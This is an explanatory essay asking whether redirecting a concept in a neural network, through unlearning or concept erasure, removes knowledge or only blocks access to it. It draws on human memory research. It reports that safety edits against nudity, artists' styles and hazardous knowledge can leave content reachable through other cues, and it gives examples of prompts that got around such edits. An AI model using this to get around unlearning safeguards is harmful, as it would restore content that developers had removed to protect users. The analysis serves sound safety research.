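# Does redirecting a concept to a substitute remove the knowledge or only block access to it?

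## Knowledge that is lost and knowledge that cannot be reached

Engineers redirect a concept by training or editing a neural network so that a prompt that used to bring up one concept (the old content) brings up another (the substitute). People do something similar when they meet an unwelcome reminder by thinking of something else. *Neural mechanisms of motivated forgetting* (Anderson and Hanslmayr, 2014) describes how such a reminder usually brings a short flash of the memory and its feeling, followed by an effort to get rid of both. When either method works, the old content stops appearing, which could mean that nothing of it is left or that the usual prompts no longer lead to it. A company that has redirected a model away from the recipe for a weapon would want to know which, because in the second case somebody else might get the recipe back.

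### Available and accessible memories

Everyday forgetting shows that knowledge can be out of reach without being lost. Cleary and Schwartz (2025), in *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, tell how one of them sat down on a plane across the aisle from a famous actor. He could list the actor's films and even some of the characters, but he couldn't recall the name, Duvall, until it suddenly came to him. Psychologists call this a tip-of-the-tongue state, the feeling that one surely knows a word and is about to remember it. Brown (1991), in *A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience*, reports that it happens to people about once a week, mostly with names. In one diary study that Brown reviews, people recalled the missing word within an hour in 38% of cases, and in another they eventually recalled 96% of the words. One researcher gave up on a word, but it came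 to him an hour and 39 minutes after he had started trying to recall it, and he didn't remember thinking about it in the last hour.

For that hour and 39 minutes, anyone judging only by his answers would have thought he had never known the word. Recognition speed can be a subtler sign that a word is still in memory. In one experiment, people who could not produce a word still recognised it as a real word faster than they did a comparison word. A second experiment found no such difference, though its participants took the test some minutes later, when the effect may have worn off. The feeling of knowing is weaker evidence, and Cleary and Schwartz warn against assuming that a person who has this feeling has the word in memory.

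A trace is the lasting physical change, in a brain or in a network, that carries a memory or a piece of knowledge. A cue is whatever prompts retrieval, such as a face, a reminder word or a question typed into a chatbot. The review *Using Self-Generated Cues to Facilitate Recall* sets out a principle that goes back to the psychologist Endel Tulving. Under this principle, a trace is a collection of features laid down during learning, and a cue works only to the extent that it shares information with those features. If that is right, the failure of one cue may be better evidence about the cue than about the trace.

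Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, introduced the terms still used for this distinction. Information is available if it is stored in memory, and accessible if the person can retrieve it under the current conditions. To show that information can be available without being accessible, an experiment has to keep conditions the same for all participants until the test begins. Otherwise a difference in recall might reflect a difference in what they learned.

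In one experiment, 929 high-school students around Toronto listened once to a tape-recorded list of 12, 24 or 48 words. A category name came before each word, or before each group of two or four words. For instance, "weapons" came before "bomb" and "cannon". The students knew they had to remember the words and could ignore the category names. Half of each class then got a booklet of blank numbered lines, and the other half got one with the category names printed in it.

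The gap was largest for 48 words from 48 different categories. Students given the category names recalled about 35 words (73.6%), while students given blank lines recalled fewer than 16. The gap was smaller for shorter lists and for larger categories, and for 12 words in groups of four it was too small to distinguish from chance. Everyone then took a second test with the category names. The students who had started with blank lines recalled more than before on every list except the 12 words in groups of four.

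A student who reads "weapons" might guess "bomb" without remembering it. Tulving and Pearlstone checked for such guessing using tables of the words people produce when they hear a category name. On the list with the smallest reliable gap, students given the category names wrote 3.1 more words each than students without them. Guessing would have made about 0.16 of those correct, but students actually gained 1.7 correct words. Networks raise a similar problem because they can often work out an answer from related knowledge that nobody tried to remove.

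The category names also helped students recall whole categories that they would otherwise have missed. Once students had recalled any word from a category of two or four words, they recalled the same number of its words with or without the printed name, 2.32 on average. The students with blank lines had lost access to some categories but had kept about as many of the words in them as the other students.

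Tulving and Pearlstone concluded that one cannot infer what memory holds from what a person can recall. Even with the category names, students missed more than a quarter of the longest list, and the experiment does not show whether those words were lost or needed a better cue. Access also changes when the cue stays the same. Koriat (2000) cites a later experiment in which Tulving had people recall one list three times in a row, and only about half the words came up all three times.

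### Weights, prompts and fine-tuning

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a neural network as a collection of many small computing units. Each unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its own numbers, called weights, and passes on a result. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. The results that the units pass on are called activations, and they exist only while the network is processing a particular input. A network's trace therefore lies in its weights, while its activations are closer to what a person has in mind at a given moment.

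A language model takes a piece of text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of one) that could come next. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "So long and thanks for", the model assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". It picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and computes again. After "all", the most likely next word is "the", at 0.77. Answering questions works the same way. Given a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model puts a high probability on "Charles" and then on "Darwin". Saying that the model knows the author means that its weights give that name a high probability after this prompt and others like it, not that they contain an entry for Darwin that an engineer could find and delete.

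Pretraining sets the weights this way. The model predicts the next word in an enormous body of text, and after each mistake the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the right word a little more probable. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. To redirect a concept, engineers can fine-tune on examples in which the old prompts lead to the substitute. This can succeed through any change to the weights that makes the substitute probable enough on those prompts. The change may destroy whatever produced the old answer, or it may leave that in place and override it.

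Even without interference, language models cannot always recall what they have learned. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to the answer, or when given that passage with its last sentence replaced by a direct question. They counted it as known only if the model could answer four questions about it, two in each direction, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. Across the models, reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that the model could not give directly. Calderon and colleagues compare this to having a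 word on the tip of the tongue.

The scoring criteria account for some of that gap, since one success is enough to count a fact as "encoded" and one failure in four is enough to count it as "not known". But when the models could pick the answer from a list, they did no worse on the reverse questions than on the direct ones, which is hard to explain if the fact was missing.

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove something from a trained network. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term for removing the influence of specified training data, so that the network is nearly indistinguishable from one that never saw the data. Researchers use it much more loosely, applying it to training a model to refuse, lowering the probability of certain answers, scrambling the network's internal activity, and replacing one answer with another, as in a well-known 2023 model that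 was meant to forget Harry Potter. Yoon and colleagues class replacement as editing, and hold that it overwrites behaviour without removing the influence of the data. This seems right about what such methods guarantee, but only experiments can show whether a particular redirection also destroys the old content.

A linear probe is one way to look for knowledge inside a network. Researchers run the network on many inputs whose answers they know, such as sentences in which they have labelled every noun and verb, and record the activations at one place in the network. They then train a simple classifier to predict the label from a weighted sum of those activations. If the classifier also gets new inputs right, the activations carried the information, whether or not the network would have stated it. Calderon and colleagues avoided internal readings, partly because outsiders cannot see inside the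 leading commercial models and partly because it is still unclear how reliably such readings show that a model has encoded a fact.

### Four states that look the same from outside

If a redirected network, or a person practised in thinking of something else, now gives the substitute every time, the old content could be in any of at least four conditions. Davis, Loftus and colleagues (2007) discuss versions of all four for human memory in *Forgetting*.

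The old content may be erased. Davis sets a very strict standard for erasure, requiring that every cellular and molecular change that came with the learning has reversed, because any remaining change might support some recall in a clever enough experiment.

The knowledge may survive in a weakened form. If the damage is so severe that no cue or reading could ever recover the content, this amounts to removal, even if some residue remains.

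One cue may stop bringing back a memory that is still intact. Someone who had dinner at a restaurant called Maria's Cocina might fail to recall "Cocina" a month later when a friend says "Maria", but remember it when walking down the restaurant's street.

The old and new content may instead compete, with both still in memory but only the substitute recalled. Psychologists call this interference. In Loftus's example, a witness sees a car go through a red light, hears another witness call the light green, and from then on reports green. The memory of the red light may still exist but be blocked by the green one. Some critics replied that many such witnesses had never taken in the colour, so a test of forgetting must first establish that the person or network once had the old content. Extra cues do not always help recall. *Self-paced part-list cuing* describes the robust finding that people given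 some words of a list as hints often recall fewer of the others.

The four conditions lead one to expect different results once an experimenter does more than repeat the original cue.

| Old content | Another cue | Reading of the inside | Passage of time | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | No better than for someone who never learned it | Nothing beyond what an untaught brain or network shows | No return | As slow as the first time |
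| Weakened | Worse than before with every cue, though strong cues may work | A fainter signal | No return unaided; in people, perhaps more fading | Faster than the first time, slower than for an intact trace |
| One cue's link cut | Full recall | A full signal with another cue, little with the old one | The old cue stays useless | Fast, since only the link needs rebuilding |
| Old and new compete | Good recall if the cue does not also call up the substitute | Signs of both, even with the old cue | Old content may return as the substitute fades | Fast, since only the balance needs to shift |

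These expectations follow from the descriptions of the four states, and real cases will be messier. The column on time does not apply directly to networks because their weights, unlike a person's memory, do not change between training sessions. The nearest equivalent to the passage of time is further training on unrelated material, which does change the weights.

Testing with a different cue makes it hard to tell whether redirection cut the link between the original cue and the old content or made the substitute compete with that content, because the old content should come out in both cases. Weakening the substitute and then returning to the original cue is a better test. The old content should reappear if the two were competing, whereas the cue should retrieve nothing if the link was cut. Mixed effects are also likely. Redirection could partly damage the old trace and also create a competing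 one. A damaged trace is more easily outcompeted, so signs of competition do not rule out damage.

If a new cue brings out the old content, and guessing cannot explain it, the content was still there. A failed cue does not show that the content is gone, because another cue might work. For this reason, Wixted, another contributor to *Forgetting*, thinks psychologists should not spend much time on whether a trace has completely vanished, and Davis doubts that anyone could ever prove that it has. The prospects are somewhat better for networks. Nobody can try every prompt, but researchers with the weights can inspect all of them and run each test on a fresh copy of the network. With people, the first test may alter what the second one measures, which is why Tulving and Pearlstone left their second round of recall out of the main analysis.

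## How a neural network is taught to give a substitute

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) found that running training in reverse worked badly as a way to make Llama 2, a language model from Meta, forget the Harry Potter novels, which it could recall in detail. Reversed training shows the model the text again and makes the right next word slightly less probable each time. In one of their examples, Harry introduces himself with "Hello. My name is". Making "Harry" less probable here mostly damages the model's understanding of the words "my name is", because finishing that sentence doesn't require knowledge of the novels. In other places, the novels supply a second answer. After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", the model gives almost all the probability to "Ron" or "Hermione", so if training makes "Ron" less probable, "Hermione" takes its place.

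Eldan and Russinovich trained a language model to give a plausible alternative. To their knowledge, this was the first effective unlearning method for generative language models.

### The Harry Potter method

The method requires a generic prediction for each word of the novels, meaning what a model that had never trained on them would have predicted. Training such a model would have provided these predictions directly, but Llama 2 had taken 184,000 hours of graphics processor time to train, so the method estimates them by combining two techniques.

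They began by training the model further on the novels and on made-up blog posts and discussions about them. The resulting "reinforced" model brings up Harry Potter with very little prompting. For instance, it completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione, although nothing in the prompt points to the novels. If this extra training makes a word more likely, the model probably learned to predict that word from the novels, so the generic prediction should avoid it.

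A language model computes a raw score for every token before it turns the scores into probabilities. Eldan and Russinovich combined the scores of the two models as follows:

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}})$$

Each $v$ is a list of scores, one for every token, and the baseline is the original model. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone, and $\alpha$ is a constant set to 5. Suppose "Ron" scores 10 in the baseline model and 11 in the reinforced one, while "Tom" scores 7 in both. "Ron" then drops to 10 − 5 × 1 = 5, and "Tom", still at 7, becomes the generic prediction.

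The formula fails when the baseline model already gives one name a probability close to 1, because extra training then hardly changes the scores. It can also make a name from the books more probable. If the baseline model ranks "Ron" highest but the reinforced model, which predicts the plot better, ranks "Hermione" highest, the formula lowers only the score for "Hermione", and "Ron" becomes more probable than before. When Eldan and Russinovich used the formula alone, it had no effect on basic prompts such as the one about Harry's best friends.

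Eldan and Russinovich therefore added a dictionary. They gave passages from the novels to OpenAI's GPT-4 and had it list the names and phrases specific to the books, each with a replacement that would fit the sentence but was not from the books. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" became "Skyball", "Ron" became "Tom" and "Harry" became "Jon". The dictionary had about 1,500 entries. They call the expressions from the novels "anchor terms", which is confusing because in research on image generators the anchor is the substitute.

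The researchers used the dictionary to make new training labels. They cut the novels into blocks of 512 tokens and replaced the listed expressions, so a passage about Harry at Hogwarts became one about Jon at Mystic Academy. The baseline model then predicted each next token of the altered passage. They applied the formula again, using these predictions instead of the baseline scores, to lower the scores of tokens that still reflected the novels. The highest-scoring token at each position became the label for the same position in the original passage.

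In one passage, the label for "Ron" was "her", the label for "Harry" was "Jack", and the label for "wands" was "gaze". The text before each label is unchanged from the novel and still mentions Hermione and Ron. The model therefore learns to give a generic continuation in the same context where it used to continue with details from the novels.

Training on labels that replaced names made the model write inconsistent text. In the sentence "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'", for example, the second "Harry" would get the label "Jon". Eldan and Russinovich dealt with this by leaving repeats of an expression within a block out of the training and by lowering the scores of replacements for expressions that had already appeared.

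The last step is ordinary fine-tuning on the new labels, which took about 150 small updates and one hour of processor time. They tracked the probabilities of possible next words after "Harry Potter studies":

| Training steps | "magic" | "at" | "the" | "law" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.224 | 0.167 | 0.086 | 0.000 |
| 20 | 0.219 | 0.159 | 0.166 | 0.000 |
| 40 | 0.183 | 0.146 | 0.200 | 0.013 |
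| 60 | 0.178 | 0.158 | 0.203 | 0.017 |
| 80 | 0.076 | 0.211 | 0.275 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 0.153 | 0.442 | 0.040 |
| 120 | 0.000 | 0.094 | 0.574 | 0.027 |

"Magic" lost only a fifth of its probability in the first 60 steps and almost all the rest in the next 40. The token "Div", presumably the start of the Hogwarts subject Divination, fell from 0.08 to zero within 20 steps. The zeros are probably not exact, since a language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability.

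The fine-tuned model described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director, and gave him a talking cat and a dragon as best friends. Its general abilities declined little. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell from 0.577 to 0.557. Eldan and Russinovich could suppress the novels just as well using the dictionary without the reinforced model, but the fine-tuned model's other abilities then declined more.

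A much simpler method would have been to swap the embedding of "Harry", the list of numbers that represents the word when it enters the network, with that of "Jon". They rejected this because a user could make the same swap in the prompt and translate the answer back. They write that their aim was better thought of as forgetting the link between Harry Potter and magic. By this description, the method cuts links and needn't destroy the knowledge they connect. Their abstract speaks of erasing the text from the model's memory, but adds "whenever it is prompted with its context", which would also be true if the text were still stored but inaccessible. They published the model so that others could try to extract the novels from it.

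### Targets and anchors in image generators

Image generators offer a simpler case, because the engineer chooses one substitute for one concept. A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step the network predicts which part of the picture is noise, and the prompt steers that prediction towards, say, a cat. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELECT*, describe a broad family of methods for erasing concepts from such models with a single objective:

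$$\min_{\Delta}\; D\big(f_{W+\Delta}(c_t),\, f_W(a)\big) + \lambda\, D\big(f_{W+\Delta}(C_r),\, f_W(C_r)\big)$$

Here $W$ stands for the original weights, $\Delta$ is the change to them, $f$ is the network's response to a prompt, and $D$ measures how far apart two responses are. The target $c_t$ is the concept to erase, such as Grumpy Cat, and $a$ is the anchor, such as an ordinary cat. The redirection term, on the left, is small when the edited network responds to "Grumpy Cat" as the original network responded to "cat". The preservation term, on the right, is small when the edited network responds to other concepts, $C_r$, as it did before the edit. Without the preservation term, a network that drew a cat for every prompt would fully meet the training objective. $\lambda$ sets the weight of preservation relative to redirection.

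The Harry Potter method has no separate preservation term. But most words in a novel have nothing to do with its plot, so most of the new labels should match what the model would have predicted anyway. Training on those labels has a similar effect to a preservation term.

Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, were among the first to redirect concepts in this way. To redirect "Grumpy Cat" to "cat", they had ChatGPT write 200 prompts about cats, generated 1,000 images from them, and replaced "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in the prompts. They compared two kinds of training. In one, they added noise to a cat picture and trained the network until its prediction of the noise under the "Grumpy Cat" prompt matched its prediction under the "cat" prompt. In the other, they continued ordinary training with the cat pictures labeled as Grumpy Cat.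 Matching the predictions was faster and worked at least as well, taking about five minutes per concept. They also kept training the network on ordinary cat prompts, because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat" and the network's pictures of ordinary cats might otherwise have changed too.

Kumari and colleagues also tried reverse training, and their results support the worry about "my name is". The pictures became noisier the longer they trained, and reverse training damaged related concepts more than redirection did.

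They also varied which weights the training could change. When it could change only the embedding of the target's name, a slight misspelling of the name still produced Grumpy Cat. Changing the layers that carry the prompt into the picture made the edit robust to misspellings, but a prompt less similar to the target's name could still get around it. After they redirected Van Gogh to ordinary painting, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced his Starry Night, so they had to redirect the title separately.

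Something similar happened with pictures that the network had memorised from its training data. Kumari and colleagues used rephrased prompts as anchors, but many of these also produced the memorised picture. They added the three prompts that did so most often to the targets and kept the ten that did so least often as anchors. The share of near-copies then fell from 60% to 0.3% on average over eight pictures. This is a large effect on the target prompts, but they had to search through other wordings to find out which prompts to target.

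### Calculating the edit in one step

Fine-tuning changes the weights a little at a time. In *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) calculate the new weights directly. Their method, UCE, edits the cross-attention layers, which use the prompt to guide the picture. Each of these layers multiplies a word's embedding by one matrix of weights to get a key and by another to get a value. The key determines which regions of the picture the word applies to, and the value carries what the word contributes there.

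UCE chooses a new matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_{c_i \in E}\big\|Wc_i - W^{\text{old}}c_i^{*}\big\|^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P}\big\|Wc_j - W^{\text{old}}c_j\big\|^2$$

The set $E$ contains the concepts to edit, $c_i^{*}$ is the substitute for $c_i$, and $P$ contains the concepts to protect. The redirection and preservation terms appear again, now applied to one matrix instead of the whole network. A matrix only multiplies and adds, so the minimum has an exact formula, and the edit takes less than a minute. To erase the style of the artist Kelly McKernan, Gandikota and colleagues made the matrix return for her name what it used to return for "art". For nudity, they used an empty prompt as the substitute.

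They could erase 100 artists at once, while protecting 900 others, before the pictures got noticeably worse. When they erased 500, a standard score for how well pictures fit their prompts dropped from 31.3 to 21.1. Other researchers still build on this approach. For example, *Empty SPACE* (2026) repeats the calculation in a way that leaves many zeros in the edited matrix.

The formula finds the best compromise between its two terms, so the old word usually doesn't match the substitute exactly. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model*, argue that the remaining difference allows old content to reappear when prompts get complicated, and show nude pictures from a network that had been edited to turn "naked" into "clothed". They look for the smallest change to the matrix that gives an exact match for every target. They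 also spread the edit over many layers, starting with those that process the prompt first, so that later layers need less and less change.

### The choice of anchor

Kumari and colleagues left the choice of anchor to the user and advised choosing something similar to the target or a broader category. Grumpy Cat disappeared just as well with British Shorthair or Felidae, the cat family, as the anchor. This kind of choice is still common. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026), for example, uses "person" for celebrities, "laptop" for MacBook and "robot" for R2D2.

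Others found that the choice of anchor matters more than this suggests. In *Choose Your Anchor Wisely*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) credit much of their method's performance to careful selection of the anchor and the preservation term. Zhang and colleagues tested this by erasing ten concepts with five types of anchor while holding everything else fixed. Anchors that overlapped with the target left more of it in the pictures. Unrelated anchors suppressed it more strongly but did the most damage to other concepts, especially closely related ones. On average, the best compromise was a "sibling exclusive concept", which belongs to the same category as the target but lacks its defining features. For a corgi, that might be another breed of dog.

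To find where in the network an erasure takes effect, they also copied cross-attention layers one at a time from an erased network into the original and measured how much each one suppressed the target. For celebrities, a few layers accounted for most of the suppression. For artistic styles and objects, the effect was spread across more layers, and success depended more on the anchor. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the same training objective may produce a deeper edit for some concepts than for others.

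Several recent methods choose the anchor automatically. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) searches for the best substitute for each concept and allows mixtures of several. *GRACE* (2026) derives a substitute from each prompt. It represents the prompt and the target as directions in a space of meanings and subtracts from the prompt whatever points in the target's direction:

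$$\tilde e_{\text{safe}} = e_c - (e_c^{\mathsf T}e_s)\,e_s$$

Here $e_c$ stands for the prompt and $e_s$ for the target, both scaled to length one, and $e_c^{\mathsf T}e_s$ measures how much they overlap. Removing this overlap leaves the rest of the prompt, so the substitute for a naked person on a beach should still involve a beach. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gets a similar result by having a language model rewrite each prompt. For example, "A topless woman in garden" becomes a woman in a summer dress, still in the garden.

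### Redirecting a person, or redirecting to nothing

A single concept in a language model can also be redirected by calculation. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, wanted an edit that would work however a question was phrased, so they targeted the point where the network identifies the person the question is about. Their example redirects the novelist Stephen King to Donald Trump.

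They run the network on five sentences that mention King and average the activations at the end of his name in one of the early layers, which gives the key for King. They then take the difference between the network's internal state after Trump's name and its state after King's, and add it to the layer's original output for King to get a new value. They calculate a change to the layer's weights that makes it return this value for King's key. They confine the change to directions that ordinary text hardly uses, which they estimate once per model from 100,000 Wikipedia entries. One redirection takes 21 seconds, compared with two to 40 minutes for the fine-tuning methods they tested.

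When asked for King's pseudonym, the edited Llama 3 model answers "Donald J. Trump". It completes his nickname, "King of", with "REAL ESTATE" instead of "horror", and names *The Art of the Deal* as his first novel. On plain questions about 200 famous people, the average probability of the right answer fell from 46% to 13%. On multiple-choice questions it fell only from 71% to 54%. The edit's effect therefore still depends on how a question is phrased, which Ye and colleagues wanted to avoid, though on this model it depends less on phrasing than the effects of the other methods they tried.

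They also compared substitutes. More famous people worked better, with Trump ahead of Apple's chief executive Tim Cook and the novelist Haruki Murakami, and the obscure Augustin Chaho last. An avocado worked slightly less well than a person. Ye and colleagues suggest that a model contains more knowledge about famous people, and that retrieving it overrides the old knowledge more strongly. If so, some of the effect comes from competition between the two sets of knowledge, and the old knowledge may still be there.

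The substitute need not be a concept. When Ye and colleagues redirected King to random noise, the edit worked almost as well. A widely used method called RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, relies on noise entirely. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives its objective as

$$\big\|M_{\theta}(x_U) - c\,u\big\|^2 + \beta\,\big\|M_{\theta}(x_R) - M_{\theta_0}(x_R)\big\|^2$$

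$M$ is the network's activation at a chosen layer, $\theta_0$ is its original weights and $\theta$ is its new ones. On texts to forget, $x_U$, training pushes the activation towards a random direction $u$, scaled up by the number $c$. On texts to keep, $x_R$, training holds the activation at its original value. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a later variant in which the scaling grows with the size of the original activation.

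Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forgetting*, explain that the random direction has to stay the same throughout training because, if it changed at every step, the pushes would point in unrelated directions and the activations would end up roughly where they started. With a fixed random direction, their version of the method cut a 7-billion-parameter model's score on questions about dangerous biology and hacking from 54% to 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model's score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 58% to 56%.

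Dang and colleagues then replaced the random direction with one for truthfulness, which they got from a linear probe trained to tell true answers from false ones. When they pushed the activations on dangerous texts in that direction, the score on dangerous questions fell to 28%, nearly as low as with noise, and the model also did better on a test of common misconceptions. Neither noise nor truthfulness is a substitute for knowledge of viruses in the way that a cat is for Grumpy Cat. They describe the random signal as obscuring the model's access to the knowledge, but this is a hypothesis that would need its own tests.

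Using noise as the substitute can make a model write gibberish, so Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, redirect the model to the state it is in when it can't answer. They collect 200 questions about things that don't exist, such as imaginary countries, which the model already answers with an apology. They subtract the average activation on the texts to forget from the average activation on these questions. They then train a single layer so that the texts to forget produce activations shifted by this difference. In another version, they replace the questions with harmful requests that the model already refuses.

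In one test, researchers asked about the date of a contract between two invented companies. The redirected model replied that it could not determine the date, while a model trained without that contract made up a wrong one. Admitting ignorance may therefore be more useful than the answer a model gives when it really lacks the knowledge, but it isn't evidence that the knowledge is gone.

### What the training constrains

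Redirection can succeed completely and still leave the old content in place, as a small calculation shows. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) models part of a language model as a linear store, a matrix $W$ that returns stored content when multiplied by a cue. Two cues, $c_1$ and $c_2$, might stand for "Van Gogh" and "the painter of *The Starry Night*". Both are vectors of length one, and they are orthogonal, meaning that they have no overlap, so $c_1^{\mathsf T}c_2 = 0$. Both retrieve the same old content, $h$, so $Wc_1 = Wc_2 = h$.

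An engineer now wants $c_1$ to return a substitute, $a$, and changes the store to

$$W' = W + (a-h)\,c_1^{\mathsf T}$$

For any cue $x$, the new store returns the old store's output plus $(a-h)$ times the overlap between $x$ and $c_1$. That overlap is 1 for $c_1$, 0 for $c_2$, and 0.6 for the mixed cue $0.6c_1 + 0.8c_2$.

| Cue | Old store returns | New store returns |
|---|---|---|
| $c_1$ | $h$ | $h + (a-h) = a$ |
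| $c_2$ | $h$ | $h$ |
| $0.6c_1 + 0.8c_2$ | $1.4h$ | $1.4h + 0.6(a-h) = 0.6a + 0.8h$ |

The substitution looks perfect if only $c_1$ is tested. However, $c_2$ still returns all of the old content, and the mixed cue returns a blend of the old content and the substitute. *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) derives a more general version of this result, in which an edit acts as a patch on top of the stored knowledge and other cues return mixtures of old and new content.

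For a single target cue of length one, the formula of Chen and colleagues gives exactly this edit, which is the smallest change to the matrix that makes $c_1$ return $a$. Redirecting $c_2$ as well would double the sum of squared changes to the weights. A preference for small changes therefore favours leaving the old content where other cues can reach it.

The same edit can also remove the old content. Suppose that $c_1$ had been the only cue for $h$, so that the store was $W = hc_1^{\mathsf T}$. After the edit it is $W' = ac_1^{\mathsf T}$, which no longer contains $h$. The test with $c_1$ gives the same result whether $h$ is gone or remains under another cue. Whether $h$ remains depends on whether it had other cues before the edit, and a single cue seems unlikely for a concept like Van Gogh, which appears in many contexts in a large network's training data. Real networks also pass their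 activations through many further nonlinear layers, which might turn a blend into a clear picture of either concept.

Overlap between cues is also why methods need a preservation term. If the cue for Monet overlaps with $c_1$ by 0.3, the edit adds $0.3(a-h)$ to what the Monet cue used to return. Protecting Monet corrects this. But if the protected list includes a cue that also leads to Van Gogh, such as the title of one of his paintings, the preservation term works against removal.

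The objective requires the network to give the substitute on the target prompts and to keep its old behaviour on the protected ones. It constrains the network's responses to other prompts only to the extent that those prompts resemble the target or protected ones. It doesn't require the old information to be removed from the weights, though fine-tuning that can change every weight may still destroy it.

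The design of some methods settles part of the question. Farashah and colleagues train only the image generator's text encoder, which turns the prompt into activations. A second network classifies the activations as coming from "topless woman" prompts or from their rewritten versions, and the encoder is trained to make the two harder to distinguish. If no classifier could tell them apart, the rest of the generator couldn't either, and these prompts would no longer produce nudity. Making the activations indistinguishable is a stronger requirement than matching a few pictures. But the rest of the generator is unchanged, so whatever its weights contain about drawing naked bodies is still there.

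*Differential Vector Erasure* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) changes no weights. While the network is generating a picture, the method compares the direction the picture would take for the target with the direction it would take for the anchor, and corrects the actual direction whenever it leans too far towards the target. The old content is still in the network, because anyone who runs it without the correction can get that content back.

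## How people forget by thinking of something else

Psychologists use an experiment to study something close to redirection in people. Participants learn pairs of words, then practise keeping the second word of each pair out of mind whenever they see the first. In some versions they do this by thinking of a third word, which plays the same role as the anchor in an image generator.

### The think/no-think experiment

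Anderson and Green introduced the think/no-think experiment in 2001. *Task compliance predicts suppression-induced forgetting in a large sample* (Liu, Hulbert and colleagues, 2021) reports a typical version with almost 500 young people at Southwest University in China.

The participants first learned 66 pairs of weakly related words. They saw each pair for 3.4 seconds, and then saw the first word alone and tried to say the second before the right answer appeared. They went through the list up to three times, until they got at least half of the words right. The researchers then tested them once more to record which pairs each person knew, so that they would not count words the person had never learned as forgotten.

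In the think/no-think phase, participants saw only the first word of a pair. If it was green, they had to recall its partner and keep it in mind. If it was red, they had to stop the partner from coming to mind, without replacing it with another thought. They practised recalling 16 words and suppressing 16 others, 12 times each, which took about 40 minutes. Another 16 pairs, the baseline items, did not appear in this phase. The remaining pairs were for practice.

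Participants then took a memory test that the researchers had tried to keep a surprise. They had to recall every partner word, including the ones they had suppressed. Of the words they had known at the start, they recalled 93% of those they had practised recalling, 90% of the baseline words and 80% of those they had suppressed.

Psychologists call the gap between baseline items and suppressed words suppression-induced forgetting, and here it was ten percentage points. Baseline items show how much people forget anyway between learning and test. Comparing suppressed words with practised ones would be misleading, because practice strengthens memory and would produce a gap even if suppression did nothing. Liu and colleagues also rotated the words, so that a word some participants suppressed was a baseline item for others.

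Anderson and Green had found such a gap with pairs of unrelated nouns, which participants suppressed up to 16 times. Even where suppression worked best, participants recalled about 70% of the suppressed words. Niczyporuk (2025) notes in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* that the gap remained when Anderson and Green paid people for every word they recalled. Participants were therefore probably not just withholding words. The gap also appeared with an independent cue, meaning a reminder that participants had not seen while suppressing the word. According to *Suppression-induced forgetting* (Wiechert, Loewy and colleagues, 2023), Anderson and Green thought they had found "a viable model for repression". That is a large claim given that their evidence came from lists of nouns, most of which participants could still recall.

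### Giving people a substitute

The early experiments did not establish how participants kept the words out of mind. In 2005, psychologists at Trinity University in Texas published an experiment with 72 students that tested whether thinking of something else helps.

The students learned 36 adjective-noun pairs, such as "porcelain doll", by forming a mental picture that involved themselves. They then suppressed some of the nouns twice and others 12 times. Half the students got no help with this. The other half learned a substitute noun for each adjective they would see in red, such as "goblet" for "porcelain", and had to think of the goblet to avoid thinking of the doll. In the final test, the researchers asked everyone for the original nouns but told them they could also say any other word that came to mind.

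The table gives the average percentage of original nouns that students recalled. The last three rows group the students who had no substitutes by how they said afterwards they had done the task.

| Students | Not suppressed (baseline) | Suppressed 2 times | Suppressed 12 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given substitutes | 83% | 70% | 68% |
| Not given substitutes | 82% | 83% | 82% |
| Of these, followed the instructions better | 88% | 74% | 80% |
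| Of these, followed them less well | 75% | 92% | 82% |
| Of these, often thought of something else | 85% | 77% | 73% |

Students with substitutes forgot roughly 15 percentage points more of the nouns they had suppressed 12 times than of the baseline items. Students without substitutes showed no extra forgetting on average. Those who admitted to checking or rehearsing the suppressed nouns tended to remember them better than the baseline items, while those who had mostly obeyed remembered them worse. Students who said they had often thought of something else, although nobody had told them to, also forgot more. These subgroups had only 18 people each, and each person's percentage was based on six nouns, so the individual figures are rough.

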